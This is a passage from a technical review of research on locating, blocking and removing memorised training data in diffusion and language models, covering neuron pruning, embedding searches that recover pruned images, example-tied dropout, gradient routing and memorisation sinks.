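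NeMo then looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to the caption. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.20 on ordinary captions, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and reaches 0.50 on the memorised one, which is six standard deviations above its average. NeMo would switch this neuron off in its first step, which disables every neuron more than five standard deviations from its average. If the model still copies the memorised image, NeMo lowers the cut-off by a quarter of a standard deviation, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and tries again.

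This first set contains many neurons that are not needed to prevent copying, so NeMo refines it. It switches the candidates back on one layer at a time and drops a layer's candidates from the set if copying does not return. It then tests each remaining neuron in the same way. Refinement reduced the median set size from 26.5 neurons to 4 for fully copied images, and from 674.5 to 21 for partly copied ones.

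For 28 captions, switching off a single neuron stopped the copying. For two thirds of the fully copied images, it took five neurons or fewer. Switching off the identified neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed even with 750 neurons off. About a third of the partly copied images involved 50 neurons or more, and for a few captions, switching off the more than 100 neurons that NeMo identified did not stop the copying.

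These counts are the number of neurons NeMo has to switch off to stop the model copying an image. The number involved in the copying can be far larger. Suppose the model copies an image only when ten particular neurons are all active. Switching off any one of them stops the copying, so refinement would count only one of the ten.

Most of the neurons for fully copied images were in the first value layers. Two neurons in the first of these layers accounted for 17% of the images, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers. Neither seems able to store the images themselves, because each has only 768 incoming weights, while Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each image with 16,384 numbers.

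Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the neurons they identified trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net, such as its convolutional layers, carry it out. When they switched off a random half of the neurons in a convolutional layer, the model still copied the images, though often at lower quality. If an image had depended on five particular neurons in that layer, switching off a random half would have left all five on only about 3% of the time.

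### A shared set of weights

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, searched the feed-forward layers instead, looking for individual weights. They used Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies a weight's size by the size of its inputs. A weight of 0.1 with inputs of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.4 with inputs of size 5 scores 2. For a group of memorised captions, they took the top-scoring 1% of weights and kept those that scored higher with the captions than with an empty prompt.

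Chavhan and colleagues selected weights using ten groups of ten captions. They selected less than 1% of the weights for each group, and the selections overlapped heavily. They concluded that memorisation is in a small region that many images share, and deleted those weights. But they selected the weights by comparison with an empty prompt, which also picks out weights that respond to any text. Those weights would overlap between groups whether or not they stored anything memorised.

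### Bringing the images back

Both methods counted as successful if the original caption no longer produced the image. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether other inputs still could. They pruned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with each method and left the remaining weights unchanged. They then searched for a text embedding that would make the pruned model produce the training image, adjusting the embedding step by step to reduce the model's error on that image.

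The table shows the share of images the model copied in at least one of ten attempts, for the images it had originally copied in full. The last row is a control, the same search run on an unpruned model for training images it had not memorised.

| Model and images | Original caption | 1 step | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, memorised | 20% | 73% | 79% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
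| Wanda, memorised | 0% | 2% | 18% | 49% | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Unpruned, not memorised | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 8% | 25% |

The control is needed because the search uses the target image. An embedding has more than three times as many numbers as the compressed image, so in principle it could encode any picture. After about 500 steps, the search could make the model reproduce photographs it had not memorised, so Kowalczuk and colleagues stopped at 50. After NeMo, one step was enough to make the model reproduce 73% of the memorised images, so very little of the information can have come from the search. The evidence against Wanda took more steps to appear, but at 25 steps the model copied about half of the memorised images and none of the unmemorised ones.

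On 32 images that Stable Diffusion v2.0 had memorised, the search brought back all of them after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that being able to recover an image could be evidence that it was in the training data. But at 50 steps the search recovered only 2% of the control images, which were also in the training data, so it would miss most training images if used as a membership test.

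### Scattered triggers and inconsistent weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorisation in these models is not local at all. They searched for embeddings that trigger one memorised image, starting from 100 random embeddings. All 100 searches succeeded, and the embeddings they found were even further apart than the starting points. Triggers for the image therefore exist almost everywhere in the space of embeddings.

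The 100 embeddings also produced very different activations inside the network. In the value layers, these activations differed about as much as those produced by the captions of 100 different memorised images, and in the feed-forward layers they differed only slightly less.

NeMo and Wanda chose different weights depending on which embedding triggered the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured agreement between two selections by dividing the number of weights they share by the number that appear in at least one, so two sets of four that share three would score 0.6. Wanda's selections scored below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's scored about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere, but three of its seven layers counted as perfect agreement only because NeMo selected nothing there. Wanda, by contrast, selected weights in every layer it searched. For both methods, selections for one image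 agreed about as much as selections for different images.

This is good evidence that neither method can locate a particular image, but weaker evidence that the image is spread across the whole network. Activations in the value layers depend only on the embedding, so widely scattered embeddings are bound to produce different ones. Those embeddings could still lead to the same few weights deeper in the U-Net. There is some sign of this. In the layers that process the image directly, activations differed much more between images than between embeddings for the same image, especially deep in the network. NeMo and Wanda are also bound to disagree to some extent, because NeMo searches value layers and Wanda searches feed-forward layers.

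Kowalczuk and colleagues tested the claim more directly by pruning more heavily. They applied NeMo for five rounds, each time switching off the neurons behind the newly found embeddings. After the fifth round, the search still brought back 99% of the images. With Wanda, they deleted more weights from the feed-forward layers. The table includes FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones and rises as quality falls. The unpruned model's FID was 14.4.

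| Share of weights deleted | Images brought back in 50 steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.9 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.2 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.4 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.3 |

Wanda could therefore remove the images only by damaging the model. With 10% of the weights gone, the model also did badly on paraphrases of the memorised captions, so the deleted weights were also used for ordinary subjects. Storing the images across many weights would produce the gradual decline, but a general loss of ability could also cause it. Deleting a random 10% of the weights would help distinguish these explanations.

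### Retraining the whole model

As an alternative, Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained every weight. They used a pruned model to generate substitute images that resembled the memorised ones without copying them. In each pass over the memorised images, they searched for embeddings that still triggered the originals and trained the model to produce the substitutes instead. They also trained it on ordinary images and captions to preserve its general abilities. Removing the 112 images took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

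After five passes, a 50-step search recovered 2% of the images, and FID improved slightly to 13.6. The same method left 6% recoverable in Stable Diffusion v2.0. Two existing methods for erasing whole concepts, such as an artist's style, left 97% and 98% recoverable in v1.4, and a method for unlearning single images left 39%.

The share of images recovered depends on how hard the tester searches. A 100-step search from random starting points recovered 29% of the images from the retrained model. The control searches recovered 8% of unmemorised images, but they started from the images' own captions. When Kowalczuk and colleagues also used 100-step searches during retraining, the share recovered from the retrained model fell from 29% to 5%. Retraining therefore removed much more than light pruning did, but an image may still be in the model even if one search fails to recover it.

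Removing the images by retraining the whole network does not show that the whole network stored them. Hase and colleagues found the same problem with facts in language models, where the success of an edit was a poor guide to where the fact was stored. Kowalczuk and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters instead of the whole model, but this failed to remove the images. That failure may reflect the limits of small adjustments more than where the images were stored.

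### Blocking a trigger and erasing an image

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both found that switching off a few neurons can break the link between a caption and its image, and Hintersdorf and colleagues had already attributed the copying itself to other parts of the network. But their abstract described single neurons as "responsible for memorizing particular training samples", a claim the later results do not support. The neurons NeMo identifies are necessary for the original caption to produce the image, but the image can remain stored in the model when they are switched off.

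Whether blocking the caption is enough depends on who has access to the model's weights. A company that offers a model only through a website controls what users can enter, and Kowalczuk and colleagues accept pruning as a useful first layer of protection in that setting. Someone who downloads the weights can search for other embeddings that reproduce the image. A developer who must delete a person's photograph cannot rely on a method that leaves the photograph recoverable.

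NeMo's neurons would appeal to an auditor because there are so few of them. Four of them have 3,072 incoming weights in total, so the Hessian for those weights would have only about 9.4 million entries. But the neurons seem to hold the link from the caption to the image, so examining them might reveal a memorised caption but little about the image. Neither paper ran a membership test on those weights alone.

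### Later methods

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared each cross-attention head's behaviour with and without the prompt. In the first few of the 16 cross-attention layers, memorised captions changed the behaviour of a few heads much more than the rest. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, weakening the three most affected heads in each of the first four layers cut the average similarity between generated and training images from 0.51 to 0.16. The score for how well the images matched their prompts also fell, from 0.30 to 0.26. Doing the same in the other twelve layers instead lowered the similarity only to 0.22 and reduced the matching score more.

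The chosen heads contained 61% of NeMo's neurons overall and 77% of those in the first four layers. Each layer has eight heads, so three chosen at random from each would contain about 38% of the neurons in those layers. The overlap between the two methods in the first four layers is therefore about twice what chance would produce, which supports the idea that captions act through a limited part of cross-attention.

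Lian and colleagues also used the most affected heads in just two layers to detect memorised captions. They found 78% of these captions at a false positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.98. Tests that use such a small part of a network rarely come this close to the best existing method, which found 83%. But the other prompts came from different sources, and some were written by a language model, so differences in style may have helped. The test separates memorised captions from other prompts, and most of the training data was never memorised in this sense.

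Their method weakens the heads while the model generates an image and leaves the weights unchanged. They did not test it against optimised embeddings, so it is unknown whether the model could still reproduce the images through other heads. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) also leaves the U-Net unchanged. It traces copying to the embeddings of the end-of-text marker and the padding after the prompt, and replaces the padding with other tokens.

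*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) prunes the attention heads that contribute least at low noise levels, so that the smaller network has less capacity to memorise, and then fine-tunes it. It does not look for the weights that hold a particular image.

Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, accept that memorised information may remain in the weights and aim only to keep it out of the generated images. They found that copying depends on different tokens for different captions. Fully copied images often involve unusually strong attention to the end-of-text marker, while partly copied ones do not. Their method therefore looks for attention spikes separately for each caption, weakens them, and steers the model away from the image it would otherwise have generated. Anyone with the weights can run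 the model without this step, and the original captions will then reproduce the memorised images.

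## Training methods that confine memorisation to chosen neurons

The experiments so far looked for memorised data in models that were already trained. Some researchers instead choose in advance which neurons should store it, by controlling which ones each training example can change. They can then delete those neurons and measure how much of the memorised data is lost.

### Example-tied dropout

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random selection of neurons at every training step. After searching for the neurons responsible for memorising individual images, Maini and colleagues designed a version of dropout in which the selection depends on the image. Some neurons in each layer stay on for every image, and the rest form a memorisation pool. Each training image gets a fixed random selection from the pool, which is on only when the network trains on that image. The whole pool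 is switched off at test time.

Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which 40 are always on, and each image is assigned 20 of the other 60. The 40 train on every image, so they mostly learn features that many images share. Each of the other 60 trains on only a third of the images, and an image's combination of 20 is almost certainly unique. The network can therefore use that combination to memorise that one particular cat image is labelled "lorry".

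Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 this way on three image datasets in which 10% of the labels were wrong. For mislabelled images, the table shows the share that the model assigned to their wrong labels.

| Data | Memorisation pool | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | on | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| | off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
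| MNIST | on | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| | off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | on | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| | off | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

With the pool off, the CIFAR-10 network reproduced only slightly more of the wrong labels than a network that had never seen the images would. It misclassified 17.3% of new images, and because each image has nine possible wrong labels, it would match a randomly chosen one about 1.9% of the time. Most of the images with unaltered labels that it now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, so a network would have to memorise them to reproduce their labels.

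The pool is thus close to a separable subset for the wrong labels, but only because the training method created it. A control network that Maini and colleagues trained with ordinary dropout learned 99.5% of the wrong labels. The pool made up 60% or 70% of each layer in the CIFAR-10 run (the paper's tables give different figures). Raising the always-on share from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on correctly labelled training images from 86.9% to 95.0%, but it also increased the share of wrong labels that the network still gave after the pool was switched off, from 2.8% to 6.9%.

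The always-on neurons also kept some membership information. With the pool off, the CIFAR-10 network was still 8.1 points more accurate on correctly labelled training images than on new ones, compared with 20.6 points with the pool on. A tester who guesses "member" whenever the network classifies an image correctly would be right 54% of the time with the pool off, down from 60% with it on.

### Corruption with a pattern

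The rise in test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7% is relative to the same network before the pool was switched off. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, compared example-tied dropout with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-9 with half its capacity always on reached 88.0% test accuracy with the pool off. An ordinary network of half the size reached 89.9%, and a full-size one reached 90.9%.

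They corrupted 1,000 training images by giving them random wrong labels, swapping the labels of two classes, or adding a visual trigger and giving every image with the trigger the same label. The table shows how often the networks gave corrupted images their true labels, averaged over the three kinds of corruption.

| Network | True label given | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, ordinary training | 15.2% | 90.9% |
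| Half size, ordinary training | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Example-tied dropout, pool off | 57.0% | 88.0% |

Halving the network's size gave part of the benefit without any special training. Example-tied dropout worked well on random wrong labels but failed on triggered images. These images all share the same pattern, so the always-on neurons learn it like any other useful feature.

Schoepf and colleagues' own method works on a network that has already been trained. It adds new neurons, unlearns the corrupted images that the developer knows about, and then trains again on all the data, with the known corrupted images assigned to the same selection of new neurons. Any corruption the network relearns tends to go into that selection, which the developer then deletes. In a trigger experiment where the developer knew about only half of the corrupted images, the share of corrupted images on which the original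 neurons followed the trigger fell from 99% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. These experiments measured labels, which cannot show whether the original neurons still held other traces of the images.

### Why natural text is hard to separate

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, applied the idea to language models. They first asked why removal after ordinary training works so poorly. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they added random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, two of the search methods that Chang and colleagues had compared, to find and delete the neurons that held the repeated text.

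Integrated gradients removed the random sequences with little damage to the model but worked less well on the natural stories. Hard Concrete also did more damage when the repeated text was natural. Studies that plant random sequences in the training data may therefore make removal look easier than it is for real memorised passages.

Ghosal and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why memorised text might become entangled with general language ability. In a two-layer linear network, training from a suitable starting point ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that memorising a passage requires a total change of 1. Putting it all in a new direction adds 1 to the sum. Spreading it as 0.2 over five directions, four of which already have a weight of 0.1 for general language, adds only 0.36. Training therefore spreads the memory, and deleting it later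 disturbs the general directions. The proof assumes that the memory can be divided this way, and real language models are not linear, so the result gives a reason to expect entanglement but does not establish how much there is.

### Gradient routing

The obvious remedy is to stop memorised text from changing the general neurons. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this for chosen topics rather than memorised text. The whole network computes the output as usual, but a mask chosen for each training example blocks that example's gradient from reaching some of the neurons. In one experiment, they directed the learning from stories that mentioned forests or trees into extra neurons, then deleted those neurons.

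Cloud and colleagues' method worked even when they labelled only some of the stories, because the extra neurons also picked up the topic from unlabelled ones, an effect they call absorption. Absorption probably depends on the stories having something in common, so it is unlikely to help with a memorised record that resembles nothing else in the data.

Ghosal and colleagues tried the same approach on memorisation. They let repeated stories change only the memorisation neurons and other stories change only the general ones. Even before they deleted anything, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model. The repeated stories made up 39% of the training sequences, and the general neurons could learn nothing directly from them.

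Deleting the memorisation neurons then made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. Ordinary stories never changed those neurons, but the neurons still contributed to the model's output on such stories. For example, if the right output is 10 and the memorisation neurons add 2, the general neurons learn to supply 8, so the output falls to 8 after the deletion. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and because of it, deleting neurons can harm a model's general ability even if those neurons learned only from memorised text.

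Later versions of gradient routing address this problem. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, switched off the topic's neurons while the model trained on text known to be about other things, so that the remaining neurons learned to work without them. They used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Afterwards, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, about as many as models that had never trained on the biology articles (85 to 92 million). A model trained normally and then made to unlearn biology needed only 13 million.

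Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted topic its own small modules and scaled the approach to 5 billion parameters. Models with a topic's modules deleted performed much like models trained without that topic's data.

Knowledge of a whole topic can evidently be confined to a separable part of a model, but these tests measured how well the models predicted text on the topic, which may not reveal traces of single documents. Roland and colleagues' model of 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, but about half of the batches from those topics also trained the shared parameters. Deleting a module would leave whatever those batches had stored in the shared parameters.

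### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' solution builds on example-tied dropout. In each fully connected layer of their 344-million-parameter model, 70% of the neurons are always on and learn from all the text. The other 30% are the sinks. Each document's identifier determines which 30% of the sinks are active for it, so a repeated document always uses the same ones. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 1,230 sinks, and each document uses about 370 of them. Many documents share each sink. After training, the model runs without any of the sinks.

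The shared neurons can also memorise a document, so the method relies on forgetting. A model learns a repeated passage a little each time it appears, and training on other text partly undoes this. If a passage returns after 40 other sequences, the shared neurons have had 40 interfering updates, while each of its sinks has had about 12. The sinks therefore retain the passage better. Once they enable the model to predict the passage well, its loss is small, and so are the updates that would store it in the shared neurons.

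Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget!*, found evidence of this kind of forgetting in Pythia models, which were trained in the ordinary way. Other training data pulled the parameters in conflicting directions and made the models forget text that appeared many times, which would explain why such text needs so many repetitions to be memorised. The researchers also stopped the final models from producing memorised text by changing a small set of highly influential parameters. This is evidence about ordinary training, which experiments with sinks cannot provide, but it concerns only recitation.

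With the sinks turned off, Ghosal and colleagues' model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same repeated data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The model also had a better trade-off between forgetting the stories and staying accurate than either method that removes memorisation after training.

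They then trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection, and a small part was 5,000 repeated children's stories. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Training with sinks and then switching them off closed more than half of this gap, while the loss on new stories stayed about as low as with ordinary training.

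The method needs to recognise repeated documents. It tolerated a wrong identifier in up to 10% of repetitions but worked much worse at 50%. In the larger experiments, the identifier was a hash, a code computed from the document's exact tokens. Two copies that differ by one word would therefore use different sinks, and the shared neurons might memorise what the copies have in common.

### Membership after the neurons are gone

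Maini et al., Ghosal et al. and Schoepf et al. did not run membership tests on their models after removing the chosen neurons. Ghosal et al. mention membership inference as a reason to worry about memorisation, but they measured only loss and left tests of adversarial extraction to future work.

Their loss figures suggest that a membership test would still work. Suppose new stories have a loss of 2 per token. After ordinary training, repeated stories would have a loss of about 0.01, and closing half of the gap to new stories would raise it to about 1. The model would then give the correct next token a typical probability of 37% in a repeated story and 14% in a new one. That difference should be easy to detect over a whole story, although most training records appear far fewer times than these stories did.

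The closest experiment is in *Models Designed to Forget* (2026), which describes an image classifier that keeps information about individual training images in a separate memory. Deleting an image's entry is meant to make the classifier forget it. When the researchers disconnected the whole memory and ran membership tests on the rest of the network, the scores for forgotten images were close to guessing. But disconnecting the memory also lowered the classifier's accuracy substantially, which could itself have weakened the tests. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test.

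In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's language model, pruning lowered a loss-only test's AUC from 0.90 to between 0.65 and 0.74. Running the same test on a model trained with sinks, with the sinks on and then off, would show whether choosing in advance where memorisation goes removes more of the signal than pruning does.

An auditor could also use the sinks to test whether a model had trained repeatedly on a document. In the 344-million-parameter model, one document's sinks have about 18 million weights, far too many for an exact Hessian. But anyone who knows how identifiers select sinks can work out which ones a document would have used, whether or not it was in the training data. The auditor could run the model on the document with those sinks on, then again with another document's sinks on. If the model had trained on the document repeatedly, the document's own sinks should lower the loss much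 more than the other document's. This test would not work on an ordinary model, because ordinary training does not assign neurons to documents.
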